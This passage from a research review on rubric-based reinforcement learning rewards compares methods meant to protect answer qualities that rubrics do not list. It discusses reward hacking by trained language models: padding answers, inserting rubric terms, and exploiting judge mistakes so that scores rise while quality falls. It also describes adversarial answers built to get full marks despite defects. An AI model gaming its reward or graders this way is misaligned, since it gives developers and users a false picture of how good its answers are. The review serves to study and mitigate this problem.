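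The improvement also varies within writing. On WritingBench, which uses criteria specific to each prompt, rubric training raised the 4B model's score from 49.2 to 64.6 and the 8B model's from 53.9 to 68.1. On Creative Writing v3, it raised the 4B model's score by 7.2 points but the 8B model's by only 2.8, while supervised fine-tuning on selected answers raised the 8B model's score by 7.8.

Li and colleagues found a similar split when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base. Reinforcement learning scored higher than fine-tuning on WritingBench (76.3 to 72.3) but lower on the creative benchmark (62.9 to 66.9). Rubric rewards may help more with writing whose requirements can be listed than with fiction, though only language models graded these outputs.

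### Subject or rubric shape

The four domains differ in their rubrics as well as their subjects. The science rubrics, which come from Gunjal and colleagues, average 7.5 criteria per question, with graded levels of importance and some negative weights. The rubrics for the other three domains come from RubricHub and average 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. Science may have lost less than medicine because of its subject, its shorter rubrics or their negative weights, but four domains are too few to tell which.

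Both studies with Qwen2.5-7B took their medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, which removes part of the problem, and medicine still came out worse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the stronger training judge, overall ratings fell about three times as far in medicine as in science. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, medical answers grew to 3.8 times their original length and science answers to 1.7 times. Science can therefore have a milder result without short graded rubrics, although RubricHub's science rubrics may still be shorter than its medical ones.

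The win rate also depends on the kind of test question. On RubricHub's test questions, Ryu and colleagues measured a win rate more than 35 points higher in science than in medicine. On outside benchmarks, the same models won 7.1 percent of comparisons on HealthBench and 16.1 percent on ResearchQA, a gap of 9 points. The science win rate fell from 38.6 to 16.1 percent even though the subject, rubric and policy stayed the same, so a result for "science" may reflect the test questions as much as the field.

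Li and colleagues came close to separating the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric. They kept the medical and science questions of Gunjal and colleagues and replaced only the rubrics, using RubricHub's method to write new ones. With the new medical rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1, and the new science rubrics also raised the ResearchQA score. Changing the rubric alone can therefore make a large difference to what a policy learns.

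But both benchmarks mainly reward coverage, so the gains don't show whether the answers became more or less appropriate. Scoring the same policies on the four general criteria would help answer that. The original medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, like the science rubrics, so if long checklists cause most of the harm in medicine, the policy trained on the original rubrics should have kept more of its appropriateness than the one trained on the new rubrics.

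## Training methods meant to protect unlisted qualities

The simplest way to protect an unlisted quality is to list it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this by adding one general criterion to every medical rubric, which required the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Other methods search for missing criteria automatically or change how the listed ones count. Nearly all of these methods raise some benchmark score, but a higher score shows that a method protects an unlisted quality only if the benchmark measures something the new reward leaves out.

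### One general criterion for every prompt

The added criterion's weight was the rubric's original total weight divided by the number of ProRubric paragraphs for that prompt. With two to five paragraphs, the criterion determined between a sixth and a third of the reward. That large share may be why it worked better than a similar attempt by Ryu and colleagues, who added two general criteria to rubrics of more than 30 criteria and saw almost no benefit.

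| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum with the criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with the criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Appropriateness rose by 6 to 8 points but stayed well below the starting model's 54.1. Coverage did not fall according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores. It fell by 1.8 points with either reward according to scores from Doubao-lite, which tends to rate longer answers higher.

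However, the new criterion nearly repeats the test. The physicians' consensus criteria penalize an answer that buries a referral in unrequested text, and training a policy to stay in scope teaches it to avoid this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges the overlap and leaves the criterion out of ProRubric for this reason. GPT-5.6-luna also gave higher scores after the change (from 14.4 to 18.0 with the weighted sum), but it applied the same consensus criteria, so using a second judge doesn't remove the overlap.

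The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. It failed 54.0 percent of the starting model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 52.0 percent of a sample of those failing verdicts as unwarranted. No people checked either model's verdicts. A judge that fails good and bad answers equally often adds noise without favoring either, but this judge could still discourage padding, because inserting rubric terms into an answer raised the failure rate to 81.7 percent.

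Deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57.1 percent, about the same as a harmless paraphrase. So the criterion detects extra text but hardly detects missing advice. The editing test on the full reward gave a similar result. With the criterion added to the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by 3.0 points instead of 7.3, and recommending a needless, risky test, which had previously carried no penalty, lowered it by 4.6 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only half a point.

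A more independent test would compare whole answers, or give separate results for the consensus themes furthest from the new criterion, such as hedging. If appropriateness also rose on those themes, the criterion would have improved something it doesn't cover.

### Writing criteria during training

A general criterion covers faults that somebody foresaw. According to *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead updates its rubrics during training by comparing the current policy's answers with reference answers. In the ibuprofen case, a model comparing the policy's latest two-page answer with a short reference answer might identify the unrequested advice on salt and sleep and write a criterion against it.

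This resembles how Sadler's teachers discover a criterion when an essay fails to meet it. The comparison works only if the two answers differ in the relevant quality, so it won't reveal padding if the reference answers are padded too. The comparing model also has to count the difference as a fault. A model that rates thorough answers highly might instead write a criterion asking for the advice on salt.

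Wu and colleagues object that updating a rubric from current answers alone discards evidence from earlier in the run. A system that does this might add a concision criterion when answers get long, delete it once they are short, and later have to rediscover it. Their own system, AMARIS, keeps a record of earlier training steps. One language model writes a report on each answer, covering signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and what the policy should learn next. Another summarises the reports for that step, looks up recent and similar summaries from earlier steps, and edits the rubric by adding, rewording, deleting, reweighting, merging or splitting criteria. The records include past edits, so it can check whether a similar fix has already failed.

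The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for up to 400 steps. The best AMARIS policy scored 41.6 percent on the GPQA-Diamond exam, compared with 38.8 percent for the best policy trained on a fixed rubric and 35.0 percent for the starting model. The difference between the two trained policies is between five and six questions out of 198. The published margins come from testing one trained policy five times, so they don't include variation between training runs. The model that writes the reports may also receive the correct answers, which could influence the new criteria.

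AMARIS beat the best alternative by 3.0 points on HealthBench and by 3.5 on WritingBench. Both benchmarks score responses against criteria, so neither result is good evidence about unlisted qualities. An outside test matters even more when the rubric keeps changing during training, because the reward at step 400 no longer measures what it measured at step 50.

*MetaRubric*, which also revises its rubrics during training, tests whether timing matters. With the full method, Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Retraining the same model from the start with the final rubrics fixed gave 9.04, lower than the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO with a static judge. These are single runs, but the result fits the covariance argument, in which the most useful criterion depends on the current policy's answers. A criterion penalizing a fault that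 appears late in training may provide little signal at the beginning.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's gaps before any training. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model try to produce a work that satisfies every criterion but still isn't good. By Sadler's test, a set of criteria is sufficient if nobody can produce such a work.

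The attacking model writes an answer to the prompt that contains a deliberate defect but should still meet every criterion. A second model checks that the answer gets full marks, and a third checks that the defect is present and seriously harms the answer. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

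In one example, the question is about the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, while the repaired rubric also checks for the false claim. Repairs raise the average number of criteria only slightly, from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, because many of them reword an existing criterion.

Rubrics are more accurate when the attacker writes out the bad answer than when it only describes possible defects. Yang and colleagues measured how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Accuracy was 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the prompt, 71.7 percent when the attacker only described defects, and 77.1 percent with the full procedure, which includes writing out the bad answer. An imagined defect may be something the rubric already catches,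 or something that doesn't matter.

Whether this protects concision or emphasis depends on the model that confirms the defects. If that model doesn't count padding as serious harm, the rubric stays the same. Like the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, the repaired criteria must also be self-contained, which makes them better suited to checking facts than emphasis.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare whole answers, which does test qualities the reward did not cover. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the correction for length.

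| Training rubrics | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Written directly from the prompt | 32.9 | 30.2 |
| Refined by the method of Zhang and colleagues | 40.0 | 31.9 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 |

RubricArmor had the highest length-controlled score for all three models, though its lead over the next best method was only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B. Yang and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. More than half of the 12-point gain in the table disappears after the length correction, so longer answers probably account for much of it even with repaired rubrics. Unrepaired rubrics also raised the length-controlled win rate. The runs show that repaired rubrics can lead to answers that GPT-4.1 rates better overall, but they can't show that repairing a rubric would prevent the reversal seen in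 medicine, because that reversal never occurred in them.

### Balancing the listed qualities

Sometimes the rubric lists conciseness but gives it so little weight that training makes it worse anyway. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria used in chat training into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As the total reward rose, the communication style score stagnated, and the score on its conciseness criteria fell steadily.

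Their remedy is to let answers compete on each dimension separately. Write $r_{i,d}$ for the score of answer $i$ on dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ for the mean and standard deviation of those scores among the answers sampled for the prompt. The method standardises each dimension and takes a plain average over the $D$ dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

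GRPO then standardises $R_i$ as usual. Suppose the rubric in the ibuprofen example gains the criterion "answers in under 100 words", which has a weight of 1 and forms its own dimension. The last two columns show the resulting advantages.

| Answer | Content points | Under 100 words | Weighted sum | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6/8 | yes | +0.51 | +1.22 |
| Rambling | 6/8 | no | −0.17 | −0.41 |
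| Two pages | 8/8 | no | +1.18 | +0.59 |
| No alternative to ibuprofen | 4/8 | no | −1.52 | −1.41 |

Training now reinforces the short answer most strongly, although the criterion's nominal weight hasn't changed. But if no sampled answer is under 100 words, they all get the same length score and the length dimension contributes nothing, so the method can't help a policy that has stopped writing short answers. A single wrong verdict on length also now counts about as much as several wrong verdicts on content.

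Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps and averaged its test scores over the last third of the run, when reward hacking usually appears. Balancing the reward raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat test, from 67.4 to 72.5. Averaging the dimensions without standardising them lowered it to 64.8, presumably because the dimensions with the widest spread then dominated. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 49.7 percent with the balanced reward and 40.7 percent with the ordinary one, a difference of about 18 questions. These gains are among the largest that any of these methods produced on tests outside the rubric. However, Xia and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between training runs, and earlier runs of a model this size differed by almost 9 points on GPQA-Diamond.

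Balancing slowed the growth in the length of chat answers but didn't stop it. At the last checkpoint, the balanced policy's answers were 13 percent shorter than the ordinary policy's, though they had grown by more than a third over the previous 200 steps.

### Adding an overall preference

Balancing can't help a quality that no criterion mentions. To protect such qualities, Xia and colleagues use the older kind of reward model, trained on people's preferences, which may have learned to reward qualities that no rubric writer listed. Much of its score overlaps with the rubric, so they first remove the part that the rubric can predict.

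With a single rubric dimension, the calculation is short. Let $r$ be an answer's standardised rubric score, $p$ its standardised preference score and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The part of the preference that the rubric doesn't explain, rescaled to the usual spread, is

$$u=\frac{p-\rho r}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6. An answer that is one standard deviation above average on both the preference model's score and the rubric score gets $u=0.5$, because the rubric score already accounts for most of its preference score. An answer with the same preference score but an average rubric score gets $u=1.25$. The extra credit therefore goes to qualities that raise the preference score but that the rubric does not measure.

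The leftover part of the preference model's score may reflect good judgment, but it also includes the model's biases, which could favor surface features such as bold headings. Gunjal and colleagues criticized such models for overfitting to length and formatting. Rescaling can make this worse. If the two scores correlate at 0.95, the formula magnifies the leftover, including any noise in it, about threefold.

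Xia and colleagues tested the combination only in chat, where a suitable preference model was available. The combination scored 79.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 77.1 for the preference model alone and 67.4 for the rubric alone. Most of the improvement over the rubric came from adding a preference model, and removing the overlap added about 1.5 points compared with summing the two rewards. No people rated the answers, and Arena-Hard is a weaker test here than it was for balancing, because the new reward includes a model trained to predict much the same thing as the benchmark measures.

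### Scoring support and concision beside the criteria

*MetaRubric* begins by measuring judge error. It took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent.

Their method therefore asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts. Two further scores apply to the whole answer. If $S$ is the resulting rubric score, $U$ measures how well the answer's claims are supported overall, and $Q$ is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision, then the rubric reward is

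$$R=\min(S,U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

This rewards concision directly. If both ibuprofen answers are fully supported, the short one scores 6/8 with a $Q$ of 1, for a reward of 0.75. The long one scores 8/8, so its reward would be 0.70 with a $Q$ of 0.4 and 0.80 with a $Q$ of 0.6. The short answer therefore gets the higher reward only if the judge recognises the padding and rates it harshly. Even the worst possible $Q$ only halves the reward.

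Another part of the reward has the opposite effect. A small language model reads each answer and uses it to answer factual questions about the case, and the policy earns points for every question that model answers correctly. This makes it harder to get credit for missing content, but it also adds another reward for including facts.

*MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO on all four of its medical benchmarks. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, accuracy rose by 6 to 20 points depending on the model. The PubMedQA training rubrics include a criterion for reaching the correct decision, so accuracy was a listed quality. Every version of the method compared used the multiplier for relevance, coherence and concision, so the results can't show how much the multiplier contributed or whether it made answers more concise.

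### Guarding against the judge's mistakes

*Rubric Dropout* is meant to keep a policy from learning to exploit its judge's mistakes. At each training step, it ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria but always keeps at least three. Every answer to a prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with each other. A trick that satisfies one badly judged criterion then works only when that criterion is kept.

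A variant called Block Dropout drops near-duplicate criteria together. If three criteria have almost the same meaning and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time.

There is reason to expect that dropping rubric criteria at random during training does little to protect unlisted qualities. *Rubric Dropout* shows that, before GRPO divides by the spread of scores, this leaves the expected advantages unchanged apart from their scale. If two-page answers score higher than short ones on the full rubric, they still do on average when half the criteria are randomly dropped. Dropout also adds noise, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion and smaller for padded answers that pick up points across a long rubric.

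The main results fit this narrower purpose. With dropout, the 8B model's late answers scored up to 2.0 points higher on HealthBench-Hard and 7.0 points higher on ResearchQA when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, but it was scoring those benchmarks' own criteria. Dropout barely changed the best scores during training, and the science scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without it. One finding goes beyond the criteria. Late in training, the ordinary policy's answers became uniform and template-like, while policies trained with dropout gave more varied answers.

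Xia and colleagues ran a more independent test, because they used dropout as a baseline to compare with their own method. Dropout, which ignored half the criteria, raised the Arena-Hard score late in training by 2.1 points and the GPQA-Diamond score by 4.2. It may help a little with qualities outside the rubric, perhaps because the judge's mistakes had been harming those too.

### A signal for when to stop

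Stopping early is another protection, if a developer can tell when. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, called the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's own instructions, have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts, and then measure how likely the policy would have been to write those same answers without seeing the rubric. Writing $\ell$ for the average log-probability per word or piece of a word, the gap is

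$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

It is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in its prompt.

In all four training runs, the gap tracked the rubric score given by the panel of frontier models, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. A shared upward trend could explain part of this, but with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap and the panel score also peaked within 100 steps of each other, partway through the run, while the training reward kept climbing. A developer could therefore have used the gap to stop training near the panel score's peak without running the panel. This probably works because the rubric doesn't include the judge's quirks, so a policy that learns them stops getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria.

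The same reasoning suggests that the gap can't detect changes in a quality the rubric omits, because it is measured only against the rubric. A policy that had learned an incomplete rubric perfectly would have a gap of zero. The medical run with the stronger judge supports this. The gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training, but the panel, judging without the rubric, mostly preferred the starting model's answers in that run. To stop in time to protect concision or judgment, a developer would have to measure them, or at least compare whole answers, at intervals during training.

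### Once a quality is listed

Once a developer adds a quality to the reward, its score can no longer test whether training improves unlisted qualities. When "stays in scope" earns points, a rising score for staying in scope shows only that training worked on a listed criterion, and the policy may have found a shortcut to those points. If concision earns points, for instance, the ibuprofen policy could raise its concision score by leaving out the question about kidney disease. Detecting this requires a test of judgment that is not part of the reward. If the developer then adds judgment to the reward, the next check must measure a different, unlisted quality.

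Researchers can make a test less reliable without training on it. Someone who tries ten rewards and publishes the one with the best appropriateness score has selected for that score, just as choosing the best of ten checkpoints selects for luck. This selection distorts the score in the same direction as thousands of training updates would, but less severely.

Adding criteria to a rubric always leaves some qualities unlisted, but it can still help because the qualities left out can become less important each time. Skalse and colleagues compare everything omitted with the least important listed item. By that standard, deleting trivial criteria, such as the point for hydration, helps as much as adding important ones.

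A developer can hold some tests back until the reward is final. For example, a developer who adds a scope criterion after seeing poor scores on HealthBench's communication theme could wait to score the hedging and health-data themes. The developer could also wait to have people who never saw the rubrics compare a sample of whole answers. Each test is most informative the first time the developer runs it, before anyone has used its result to change the reward.
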